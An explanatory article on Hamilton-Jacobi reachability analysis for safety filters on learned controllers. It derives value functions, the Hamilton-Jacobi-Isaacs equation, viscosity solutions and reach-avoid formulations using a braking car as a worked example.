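# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for safe learning-based control

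## The question reachability analysis answers

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a control theory method that computes the states from which a controller can still keep a machine safe despite any bounded disturbance, such as wind, road slope or modelling error. It also gives the control action that keeps the machine within that set of states. Engineers have applied it to aircraft separation, automatic landing and drone flight, and more recently to controllers learned from data. A learned controller can perform its task while a safety filter built from the reachability result checks its actions and overrides them when safety requires it.

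Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall 10 metres away at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s every second. The car will crash even if it brakes as hard as it can, because its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which is 18 metres. A collision checker that looks only at positions would still pass the car, because it hasn't touched anything yet.

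LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle two metres from a large wall at 100 km/h. The region is the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable. At low speed it is barely larger than the obstacle, but it grows with the square of the speed. It can also have an odd shape. If a small aeroplane flies into a cave of narrow corridors from which it cannot escape, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no constraint now can lead to states where nothing will prevent a failure later.

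### The terms, on the car

Saying exactly which states are doomed takes a model. The state is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes what happens next. For the car these are the distance $p$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes:

$$p' = -v, \qquad v' = u + d,$$

where the prime marks a rate of change over time. The control $u$ is the acceleration that the driver or computer picks, anywhere between -4 m/s² (full braking) and 4 m/s². The disturbance $d$ lies between -1 and 1 m/s² and stands for every bounded influence the controller does not choose: a downhill slope, a tailwind, brakes that bite less than the model assumes.

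Reachability analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent. Against a disturbance that always pushes towards the wall, full braking slows the car at only 3 m/s², and the stopping distance from 12 m/s rises from 18 metres to 24. A car travelling at that speed 20 metres from the wall will stop with 2 metres to spare on a calm, level road, but will hit the wall at nearly 5 m/s under the worst disturbance, so the analysis counts its state as unsafe. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, call this treatment "robust, if potentially pessimistic". It is most pessimistic for quantities that barely change in practice, such as the wear on a brake pad, because the opponent may vary them from one instant to the next.

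The failure set contains the states that count as failure in themselves. For the car, these are the states with $p \le 0$, where it is in contact with the wall. The designer chooses this set, and it need not involve collisions. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), a vehicle on a race track fails if it leaves the track or if its speed drops below 0.1 m/s or goes above 1.5 m/s.

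Whether the car ever enters the failure set is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with. The standard approach, explained in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), is to replace it with a question about a number. The margin function $\ell(x)$ assigns each state $x$ a number that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The usual choice is signed distance to the failure set, which for the car is $\ell = p$. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur from $x$ when the control is chosen to make that smallest margin as large as possible and the disturbance is chosen to make it as small as possible.

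At 12 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the margin is 30 and the value is 6, because the car needs 24 metres to stop. At 20 metres, the margin is 20 and the value is -4, because the model ignores the collision and lets the car stop four metres past the wall. The value can never exceed the present margin, since it is the smallest margin from the present onwards. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this to write the value as the margin minus a non-negative correction for the robot's dynamics. For the car at 12 m/s, the correction is 24 metres.

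The maximal safe set consists of all states from which some control strategy avoids failure against every allowed disturbance. These are the states with positive value. Wang and colleagues, whose setting has no disturbance, also count a value of exactly zero as safe. In the car example, this adds only the state from which the car stops with its bumper just touching the wall, so the choice makes little difference.

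With a finite time horizon, the analysis gives a backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the disturbance can force failure within that time. The car at 12 m/s and 20 metres is outside the one-second tube, since after a second of braking it still has 9.5 metres left. It is inside the three-second tube, because the worst disturbance brings it to the wall after about 2.4 seconds. A short horizon can therefore classify a state as safe even though the disturbance can force failure later. In an aviation example from Mitchell and colleagues, failure means two aircraft coming within five miles of each other. The tube stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

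### Why simulation does not settle it, and why learning makes it urgent

A state is safe if there is *some* way of controlling the car that works against *every* disturbance. Simulating from the state is not enough to establish this because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a simulation can check only a single trajectory at a time. A run that ends well shows only that one controller kept the car safe under one disturbance, and a crash doesn't prove the state unsafe, since a better controller might have braked sooner.

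Testing every possible disturbance is also infeasible. If the disturbance can take just three values and can switch every tenth of a second for ten seconds, there are $3^{100}$ possible histories, roughly $5 \times 10^{47}$, for one controller and one starting state. The car doesn't require testing them all, because the worst disturbance is plainly a steady push towards the wall. For a drone in gusts between buildings, the worst disturbance is much harder to guess, and testing only a guess would not prove that the controller is safe.

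Engineers have long accepted incomplete testing, partly because they could read the controller. They can tell from a hand-written braking rule when the car will brake. A neural network trained on driving data has no such rule to read, and its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is unknown until someone tries them. The problem is worse while the network is still learning, because it has to try actions whose consequences are unknown. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) identifies correct operation during learning as an unresolved problem.

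Reachability analysis doesn't require understanding the controller, because it analyzes the car. The maximal safe set depends only on the dynamics, the bounds on control and disturbance, and the failure set, so it is the same for every controller. An engineer can compute it before training begins, and it remains valid as the learned controller changes, as long as the model is accurate.

### Reinforcement learning, and the trouble with sums

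Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. It matters here twice over, as a common source of the controllers that need supervising and as a way of computing the safety value function when other methods fail. Its word for a controller is a policy: a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each action the learner receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to good behaviour, such as metres covered. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the largest expected value of

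$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later events. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

The value function of reinforcement learning gives this discounted sum for each starting state. (It shares a name with the safety value function and measures something else.) For the best policy in a system without randomness, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of the state that comes next:

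$$V_r(x) = \max_u \left[\, r(x,u) + \gamma V_r(x_{\text{next}}) \,\right].$$

An algorithm can solve the equation by putting any initial guess for $V_r$ into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so the guesses converge to $V_r$. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network called the critic estimates $V_r$ instead, and often a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. The convergence argument doesn't cover this version, but the learner can work without the equations of motion, using only a record of states, actions and what followed.

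A sum is a poor way to score safety, however. Take two trajectories of four steps, with these costs:

- 1, 1, 1, 1
- 0, 0, 4, 0

Both cost sequences add up to 4, but if a cost of 3 or more means a collision, only the second car crashed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sums are 3.44 for the first sequence and 3.24 for the second, so minimising the discounted sum favours the crash. Subtracting each cost from 3 gives a margin at each step. The smallest margin is 2 for the first car and -1 for the second, which distinguishes the safe drive from the crash.

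If the sum penalizes only actual collisions, its undiscounted total is zero exactly when the car never crashes. But the total is the same whether the car clears the wall by a centimetre or a hundred metres. Once the designer adds it to a reward for progress, enough progress will outweigh a crash, and a larger penalty only increases the amount of progress required.

The worst moment has a Bellman equation of its own. For a system without disturbance, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives it in the form

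$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, \ell(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \,\right\}.$$

The value of a state is the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on under the best available control. It equals the current margin or the smallest margin in the best available future, whichever is smaller. A network that learns this function is called a safety critic. Unlike the usual Bellman equation in reinforcement learning, the equation for this value has no sum of rewards and no discount factor. Without the discount factor, the usual argument that errors shrink with every update fails, so applying reinforcement learning to safety problems required a way to reintroduce discounting.

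### A short history

The mathematics grew out of a missile problem at the RAND Corporation, which then did mostly military research for the US Air Force. When Rufus Isaacs joined in 1948, his colleagues wanted the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft. According to the account reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, the target could defeat each scheme they proposed with some manoeuvre, and Isaacs concluded that the question had no answer unless one also asked for the aircraft's best evasion. His 1951 report, *Games of Pursuit*, included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, finds in the report rudimentary versions of dynamic programming and of analysis that works backwards from the end of the game. Isaacs's fellow mathematicians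 complained that the theory was too hard and not rigorous, and he did not publish it outside RAND until his book of 1965. The complaint about rigour had some merit, because the value function of such a game often has kinks, where the derivatives in its equation do not exist. In the early 1980s Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions, which generalise the idea of a solution so that it is still well defined at the kinks. Mitchell and colleagues used them in 2005 to prove that one time-dependent equation describes the backward reachable tube, and released software that solved it on a grid, quickly for up to three state variables and slowly for four or five. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grids at six. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning as the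 solver and reached 18 state variables. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions from a neural method on benchmarks with up to 80.

### From a model to a filter

Applying this analysis to a learned controller takes several steps. The designer first specifies a model, including bounds on control and disturbance, and a failure set with its margin function. A solver then computes the value function $V$ using the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which turns the game between control and disturbance into a condition on $V$ at each state. Wang and colleagues recommend a grid solver when there are few state variables and the equations of motion are known, a neural network trained on the equation when there are many, and reinforcement learning when the system is available only as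 a black box. The sign of $V$ determines which states are in the safe set. Inside that set, the safety filter lets the nominal controller (the one that does the task, often a learned one) act unchanged, and at the edge it overrides that controller. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* applied all these steps to a quadrotor, which learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis modelled it as a point mass.

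Errors in the value function also affect the safety filter. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that a learned value function can err in either direction, so in rare arrangements of obstacles the network marks unsafe states as safe without warning. When the car is travelling at 12 m/s and is 20 metres from the wall, the true value is -4. If the network overestimates it by five metres, it outputs 1, and the filter lets the learned controller drive on.

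## Safety as a game and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

To compute the right value, we need to specify exactly what the control and the disturbance may do, and we need an equation that the value satisfies at every state. For the car, the solution is short enough to check by hand.

### The value of the game

Two players steer the same system, $x' = f(x,u,d)$. A controller chooses $u$ and an opponent chooses $d$, each within fixed bounds. Play starts in state $x$ at some time $t$ before zero and stops at time zero, so the horizon lasts $-t$ seconds. The score is the worst margin of the run:

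$$J = \min_{s \in [t,0]} \ell(x(s)).$$

The controller tries to maximize the score, and the opponent tries to minimize it. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the score turns a "game of kind", which one side wins, into a "game of degree".

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, define the value as

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\delta}\ \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{s \in [t,0]} \ell(x(s)).$$

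Here $u(\cdot)$ is a control signal, with one action for every instant of the run. The opponent's strategy $\delta$ is a rule that converts any control signal into a disturbance signal. The opponent commits to a rule first, and the controller then picks the best signal against it. Which player has the advantage depends on which rules the opponent may use, even though choosing second seems to favour the controller.

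### What each side knows

Mitchell and colleagues consider four ways to set up the game. In open-loop play, both sides fix their entire signals in advance, which is a poor model of a controller that reacts to what happens. Under state feedback, both sides choose based on the current state. Real controllers work this way, but the resulting game is hard to turn into a differential equation. An anticipative opponent would know the controller's whole future signal, which is unrealistic because a gust can't depend on a turn the pilot hasn't made yet.

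The game limits the opponent to nonanticipative strategies, which means the opponent knows the control up to and including the present instant, but nothing later. Formally, if two control signals agree up to time $s$, the strategy $\delta$ must produce the same disturbance for both up to time $s$.

Knowing the other side's current action can be a large advantage. Suppose the margin grows at the rate $(u-d)^2$, with both inputs between -1 and 1. An opponent who knows $u$ can set $d=u$ and hold the rate at zero. If the controller knew $d$, it could choose whichever of -1 and 1 is farther from $d$ and secure a rate of at least 1.

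There is no such advantage with the car, because full braking is the best action on any slope and a push towards the wall is the worst disturbance however hard the car brakes. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab, a robotics group, notes in its guide to the method that state feedback is enough whenever the dynamics are separable, meaning they split into a part that depends on the control and a part that depends on the disturbance. In other systems, the extra information makes the unsafe set slightly larger.

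Bansal and colleagues defend giving the disturbance an "instantaneous informational advantage", even though real wind does not observe the controller's commands. They argue that one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover it. The advantage also makes the analysis conservative. Mitchell and colleagues cite a proof that the value under nonanticipative strategies is never higher than the value under state feedback. The computed backward reachable tube may therefore include some states that a real controller could keep safe, but it won't omit any that it couldn't.

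### From a short time step to an equation

Let the players play for a short time $h$ and then continue optimally. The worst margin of the whole run occurs either during those first $h$ seconds or afterwards. If it occurs afterwards, it equals the value of the state that the system has reached by then. Choi and colleagues prove a more general version of the resulting identity, which for the plain safety value is

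$$V(x,t) = \min_{\delta}\ \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min\Big\{ \min_{s\in[t,t+h]} \ell(x(s)),\ V\big(x(t+h),\,t+h\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the principle of dynamic programming, and the Bellman equation for the worst moment is its discrete-time counterpart. To get a differential equation, let $h$ shrink. If $V$ is smooth, then

$$V\big(x(t+h),t+h\big) \approx V(x,t) + h\left( \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \right).$$

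The gradient $\nabla V$ gives how fast the value changes with each state variable, and $f$ gives how fast each state variable changes with time. Their dot product $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. Over such a short step, each player in effect makes one choice, and the opponent chooses second, so the controller can guarantee a rate of at least $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$.

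The value can never exceed the present margin, which leaves two possibilities:

- If $V$ is below $\ell$, the worst moment lies in the future. A short enough step can't contain it, so under optimal play the value after the step equals the value before it, and $\partial V/\partial t + \max_u \min_d \nabla V\cdot f = 0$.
- If $V$ equals $\ell$, the worst moment is the present one. Under optimal play the value can't fall during the step, so the same expression is zero or positive.

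A single line covers both cases:

$$0 = \min\left\{ \ell(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \right\}, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x).$$

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality for avoidance. It is an inequality because both terms must be at least zero and one must equal zero. The condition at time zero holds because, with no time left, the worst margin is the current one. A solver starts there and works backwards in time, lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon gives failure more time to happen, so the value at a state falls or stays the same as $t$ moves back from zero, and $\partial V/\partial t$ is never negative.

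The Hamiltonian, $H(x,\nabla V) = \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$, optimizes over single values of $u$ and $d$ at one state, whereas the definition of the value optimizes over entire signals. The equation is useful because it avoids enumerating $3^{100}$ disturbance histories. The values already computed for later times contain all the relevant information about the future.

The Hamiltonian is often easy to compute. When the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and each has its own range, the best and worst values of an input lie at the ends of its range, and the sign of the input's coefficient in the Hamiltonian determines which is which. The CMU Intent Lab demonstrates this for two vehicles that can each turn and accelerate, by collecting the terms that multiply each of the four inputs. The maximising $u$ is also the best evasive action at that state.

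As the horizon grows, the value may settle to a limit $V(x)$ that no longer depends on time. The time derivative then disappears:

$$0 = \min\left\{ \ell(x) - V(x),\ \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \right\}.$$

For systems without disturbance, Choi and colleagues describe the states where this limit is zero or positive as the largest failure-free set in which some control can keep the system forever. Derajić calls this maximal safe set the viability kernel.

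The stationary equation alone doesn't determine the value. If the margin never falls below -10, the constant function $V = -20$ satisfies the equation because its gradient is zero and it is below the margin at every state. This solution implies that failure is unavoidable from every state. Solving backwards in time from $V = \ell$ avoids this false solution.

### The car, solved in full

The car has $p' = -v$ and $v' = u + d$. Write $V_p$ and $V_v$ for the rates at which the value changes with distance and speed. The Hamiltonian is

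$$H = \max_u \min_d \left[ -v\,V_p + (u+d)\,V_v \right] = -v\,V_p + 4|V_v| - |V_v| = -v\,V_p + 3|V_v|.$$

The control contributes $4|V_v|$ by pushing the speed in the helpful direction as hard as it can, and the disturbance takes back $|V_v|$.

Physics suggests the solution. Under full braking and the worst push, the car slows at 3 m/s² and covers $v^2/6$ metres before it stops, which is also when it comes closest to the wall. For $v$ above zero, then,

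$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{6}.$$

Its derivatives are $V_p = 1$ and $V_v = -v/3$. Since $V_v$ is negative, the maximising control is $u = -4$ and the minimising disturbance is $d = 1$, as expected. Substituting these values gives $H = -v + 3 \cdot v/3 = 0$. The other term, $\ell - V = v^2/6$, is positive, so the smaller of the two is zero and the equation holds.

A car that is standing still or backing away is already as close as it will get, so $V = p$. The first term is then zero and the Hamiltonian is $-v$, which is zero or positive, so the equation holds again.

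When a proposed $V$ fails the test, the sign of the right-hand side can show whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A collision checker in effect uses $V = p$ at every speed. For a moving car this gives $H = -v$, so the right-hand side is negative and the function is too optimistic. Assuming that the car can slow at only 2 m/s² gives $V = p - v^2/4$. Then $H = v/2$ and both terms are positive, so the right-hand side is positive and the function is too pessimistic.

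At 10 m/s, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop without disturbance and 16.7 metres with it. If the car is 15 metres from the wall, the value is therefore 2.5 without disturbance and about -1.7 with it.

For a finite horizon of $T = -t$ seconds, the formula changes when the car hasn't had time to stop. If $T$ is less than $v/3$, the closest approach comes at the end of the horizon, and

$$V = p - vT + \tfrac{3}{2}T^2.$$

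Here $V_v = -T$, so $H = -v + 3T$. Moving the start time forward shortens the horizon, so $\partial V/\partial t = v - 3T$, which cancels $H$. At 12 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, the value is 9.5 for a one-second horizon, 2 for two seconds, -2.5 for three and -4 for four. The car stops after $v/3$ seconds, which is four here, so the value stays at -4, its infinite-horizon limit, for any longer horizon.

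### Kinks, and the solution that survives them

The derivation requires $V$ to have a gradient. For this car it does, even at $v = 0$, where the two formulas meet with the same slope. For most systems, $V$ does not have a gradient everywhere.

If the car can steer and the wall is replaced by a pillar in the middle of a wide road, a car slightly left of centre should pass on the left, and one slightly right of centre should pass on the right. The value is lowest on the centre line and rises on both sides, so its graph has a crease where the two manoeuvres are equally good. The slopes on either side of the crease differ, so on the crease there is no gradient to put into the equation. Creases also occur where two disturbances are equally bad, as in the middle of a corridor where a gust could push a drone into either wall.

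Choi and colleagues note that, when the dynamics and the margin are Lipschitz continuous in the state (their rates of change stay below some fixed bound), the value is Lipschitz continuous too. The value therefore has a gradient at almost every point, but requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists is too weak a condition.

Take a boat with no engine on a straight canal, drifting at up to 1 m/s in either direction. Failure means being within a metre of a rock at $x = 0$, so the margin is $\ell = |x| - 1$. With no control, the Hamiltonian is $-|V_x|$, where $V_x$ is the slope of the value along the canal. In $T$ seconds, the current can carry the boat to any point within $T$ metres, and the worst margin among those points is

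$$V = \max(|x| - T,\ 0) - 1.$$

It never drops below -1, which is the margin at the rock. The function $W = |x| - T - 1$ equals the margin when $T = 0$. Except at $x = 0$, its slope is 1 or -1 and its time derivative is 1, so the second term of the equation is $1 - 1 = 0$. The first term is $T$, which isn't negative. $W$ therefore passes the test everywhere except at $x = 0$, yet with five seconds left it gives a boat at the rock a value of -6, which is lower than the margin anywhere on the canal.

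$W$ at least has the right sign, but other false solutions don't. If the rock is gone and the margin is 3 everywhere, the function $3 + \min(|x| - T,\ 0)$ also satisfies the equation at almost every point. With more than three seconds left, it is negative in the middle of the canal, which marks the middle as unsafe although there is nothing to hit.

The definition of a viscosity solution supplies a test for the kinks as well. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, set it out with smooth test functions. Let $\varphi$ be a smooth function that touches $V$ at one point and stays on one side of it nearby. At that point, use the derivatives of $\varphi$ in place of those of $V$ and compute

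$$R = \min\left\{ \ell - V,\ \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla\varphi) \right\}.$$

$R$ must be zero or positive where $\varphi$ touches $V$ from above, and zero or negative where it touches from below. A continuous function that meets both conditions for every such $\varphi$, and equals the margin at time zero, is a viscosity solution. Where $V$ is smooth, a touching function has the same derivatives as $V$, so the two conditions together give $R = 0$, which is the original equation.

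At the kink of $W$, a function that is flat along the canal fits underneath. Its slope is 0 and its time derivative is 1, so $R$ is the smaller of $T$ and 1. That is positive where it should be zero or negative, so the test rejects $W$. The true value passes. (The name comes from an older construction, which adds a small smoothing term like the one for viscosity in fluid equations and lets it shrink to zero.)

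Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value of the game is the only viscosity solution. Uniqueness follows from a comparison principle: any function that passes the test from above lies at or below any function that passes the test from below, if each is on the correct side of the margin at time zero. Any two viscosity solutions both pass both tests, so each lies at or below the other, and they are equal. The same principle explains why, in the car example, the pessimistic wrong answer lies below the true value and the optimistic one lies above it.

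Their conditions are mild. The controls and disturbances must come from closed, bounded sets, and the margin must be continuous. The dynamics $f$ must be continuous, grow at most linearly with the size of the state, and be Lipschitz in the state on every bounded region. The car satisfies all of these conditions. The 2005 theorem of Mitchell and colleagues does not strictly cover it, because that theorem requires $f$ to be bounded and the car model sets no top speed.

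### The 2005 theorem and the freezing input

Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1984 that the value of a game scored only at its final time is the viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Mitchell and colleagues built on this theorem. Safety doesn't fit its form of scoring, because a crash counts even if the system later ends up somewhere harmless.

A score based only on the car's final state can be badly misleading. The car starts 20 metres from the wall at 12 m/s and brakes fully against the worst disturbance. In the model, it passes through the wall, stops and reverses back out, so it ends outside the wall despite having hit it.

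| Horizon (s) | Margin at the final time (m) | Worst margin so far (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| 4 | -4 | -4 |
| 6 | 2 | -4 |
| 10 | 50 | -4 |

Judged by the final time alone, the car is safe over ten seconds, with 50 metres to spare.

The remedy was to give the opponent one more input, a number $b$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics:

$$x' = b\, f(x,u,d).$$

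The system moves normally at $b = 1$, stands still at $b = 0$, and moves in slow motion at values in between. Mitchell and colleagues call $b$ the freezing input. An opponent who has forced the car into the wall can hold $b$ at zero until the end of the time horizon, so that the final margin reflects the crash.

The proof then has to show that this power doesn't let the opponent force a failure it couldn't force in the original game. For the same inputs, a slowed or stopped trajectory visits only states on the original one, though it may reach them later. If the opponent can force failure in the original game, it can use the same strategy in the new game and freeze the trajectory as soon as it fails, which gives a final margin of zero or less. If the opponent can't force failure, the controller can answer each of its strategies in a way that keeps the original trajectory clear of failure,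 so the slowed trajectory stays clear too. The sign of the final margin in the new game therefore shows whether the opponent can force failure in the original. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that this last step also needs a convexity condition on the disturbance, which the 2005 paper left out. The car meets this condition.

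All that remains is to compute the Hamiltonian of the new game. The opponent multiplies the rate $\nabla V \cdot f$ by whatever $b$ makes it smallest. If the rate is negative, the opponent keeps $b = 1$, and if it is positive, the opponent sets $b = 0$. The new Hamiltonian is therefore the smaller of $H$ and zero, and the theorem of 1984 gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\ H(x,\nabla V)\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x).$$

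For a failure set that doesn't move, this equation agrees with the variational inequality above. Where the value is below the margin, $H$ is zero or negative and both equations reduce to $\partial V/\partial t + H = 0$. Where the value equals the margin, $H$ is zero or positive and the value stops changing. The term $\min\{0, H\}$ prevents the value from recovering after a crash. For the car, it produces the last column of the table instead of the middle one.

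Problems with earlier versions show why the equation's exact form matters. Mitchell and colleagues report that one of their previous equations applied the restriction to negative rates only inside the failure set, which could make the solution discontinuous and was hard to compute accurately. Another took the minimum in a separate step afterwards and was unsound for some nonconvex problems.

An alternative approach computes the time until failure under optimal play. That function often jumps at the boundary of the unsafe set. For the car at 12 m/s, the time to impact approaches four seconds as the distance rises towards 24 metres, but beyond 24 metres the car never hits the wall. The time to failure is also infinite for every safe state, so it can't be used to determine which safe states are close to danger or how to move away from it. The margin-based value is continuous and varies on both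 sides of the boundary.

### What the equation takes for granted

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) notes that the dynamics $f$ enter the equation only through the Hamiltonian, so a wrong model gives a wrong Hamiltonian and therefore a wrong safe set. The disturbance can account for some model errors, but not all of them have a form it can represent. Suppose the brakes respond half a second late. At 10 m/s, with the worst-case disturbance throughout, the stopping distance rises from 16.7 to about 23.5 metres. A disturbance of at most 1 m/s² doesn't cover that delay, so the designer would have to add the state of the brakes to the model or allow a much larger disturbance.

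The safety guarantee also requires the actual disturbance to stay within the assumed bound. A car 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has a computed value of 3.3. If a steep hill pushes it forward at 2 m/s², it slows at only 2 m/s², needs 25 metres to stop, and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Widening the bound to 2 m/s² would have classified this state as unsafe, but it would also do so on level roads, where the car could stop in 12.5 metres.

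Finally, the controller must know the state. *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (2021) assumes a "fully observable state", but real controllers work from sensor estimates. If the car is 16 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, its value is about -0.7. If its speedometer reads 9 m/s, the formula gives 2.5, and the car is wrongly classified as safe.

*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) deals with this by playing the game on the estimated state. It tightens the margin to allow for estimation error and replaces the physical disturbance with one that acts on the estimate. The value then satisfies an inequality of much the same form. Both the amount of tightening and the new disturbance set can change over time.

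## Reach-avoid problems and what the zero level set proves

A car can avoid hitting a wall by never moving, but most machines also have to get somewhere. Reachability analysis therefore also covers tasks with a target, a set of states that the controller tries to enter. The target function $g(x)$ is positive inside the target and zero or negative outside. For example, if the car has to come within 5 metres of the wall to reach a charging cable, then $g = 5 - p$, where $p$ is its distance from the wall in metres.

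In the reach problem, the controller must bring the system into the target before the time horizon ends. The reach-avoid problem combines this with the avoid problem treated so far, so the controller must bring the system into the target without letting it enter the failure set first. The reach-avoid set is the set of states from which the controller can do this against every allowed disturbance.

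Reaching a target *by* a certain time is different from being in it *at* that time. A car that drives past a petrol station at 11:50 has reached it by noon, but isn't there at noon. In an August 2026 paper, Hirsch and colleagues count five standard tasks, two of which concern the final time itself. In the table, a run lasts from time $t$ to time zero, and $k(x)$ is positive in the set where the system must end.

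| Task | What the controller must do | Score of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | Be in a set at the final time | $k(x(0))$ |
| Reach | Enter the target by the final time | $\max_s g(x(s))$ |
| Avoid | Stay out of the failure set until the final time | $\min_s \ell(x(s))$ |
| Constrained terminal set | Be in a set at the final time, without failing on the way | $\min\{k(x(0)),\ \min_s \ell(x(s))\}$ |
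| Reach-avoid | Enter the target by the final time, without failing first | given below |

### Scoring a run that must arrive before it fails

The reach-avoid score is

$$J = \max_{s \in [t,0]} \min\Big\{ g(x(s)),\ \min_{\tau \in [t,s]} \ell(x(\tau)) \Big\}.$$

The innermost minimum is the lowest safety margin up to time $s$. The smaller of that margin and $g(x(s))$ is positive only if the system is in the target at time $s$ and has not failed on the way. The outer maximum takes the largest of these values over the run, since one successful arrival is enough.

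Suppose two robots cross a warehouse towards a charging pad, and $\ell$ is the clearance to the nearest shelf. Robot A reaches the pad, then rolls off it and hits a shelf. Robot B clips a shelf on the way and then parks well inside the pad.

| Robot | Moment | $g$ | $\ell$ | Lowest $\ell$ so far | Smaller of $g$ and lowest $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | -6 | 5 | 5 | -6 |
| A | 2 | -2 | 3 | 3 | -2 |
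| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 4 | -3 | -1 | -1 | -3 |
| B | 1 | -6 | 5 | 5 | -6 |
| B | 2 | -2 | -1 | -1 | -2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | -1 | -1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | -1 | -1 |

The score is the largest number in the last column, which is 1 for robot A and -1 for robot B. Robot A succeeds even though it crashes later. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* that the score ignores everything after arrival.

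This can matter a great deal. The car at 12 m/s and 20 metres from the wall has a safety value of -4, so the worst disturbance will make it crash. Its reach-avoid value for the charging target is 2.5, because it will certainly pass through the zone within 5 metres of the wall before it hits the wall. (The smaller of $5-p$ and $p$ is largest at 2.5 metres.)

A designer who wants the car to stay safe after reaching the target can replace $g$ with the smaller of $g$ and the safety value, here $\min\{5 - p,\ p - v^2/6\}$. The new target includes only states near the wall from which the car can still stop. The car in the example now fails the task, since the worst disturbance keeps the second term at or below -4 while the car is moving forwards. Hirsch and colleagues mention earlier work that uses this approach to split a "reach-always-avoid" task into a reach-avoid task followed by an avoid task.

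### The double-obstacle equation

The value of the game with this score satisfies

$$0 = \min\left\{ \ell - V,\ \max\left\{ g - V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V) \right\} \right\}, \qquad V(x,0) = \min\{\ell(x), g(x)\}.$$

$H$ is the same Hamiltonian as before. Mathematicians call this a double-obstacle equation, where an obstacle is a function that the solution may not cross rather than a physical object.

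The outer minimum keeps the value at or below $\ell$, as in the avoidance equation. The inner maximum keeps it at or above the smaller of $g$ and $\ell$, because the controller can always get that score at the present moment. Between these bounds, the last term applies and the value stays constant under optimal play.

Each case occurs for the car. With no time limit, its value is the smaller of $p$ and 2.5.

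- More than 2.5 metres from the wall, the value is flat, so $\nabla V$ and $H$ are zero. The term $g - V = 2.5 - p$ is negative, the inner maximum is zero, and the equation holds.
- Closer than 2.5 metres, the value equals the safety margin. The ceiling term is zero and the inner maximum is positive, so the equation holds again.
- The floor matters when time is short. If the car is 4 metres from the wall and backing away at 3 m/s with half a second left, it can't turn round in time. The best moment is the present one, and $V = g = 1$.

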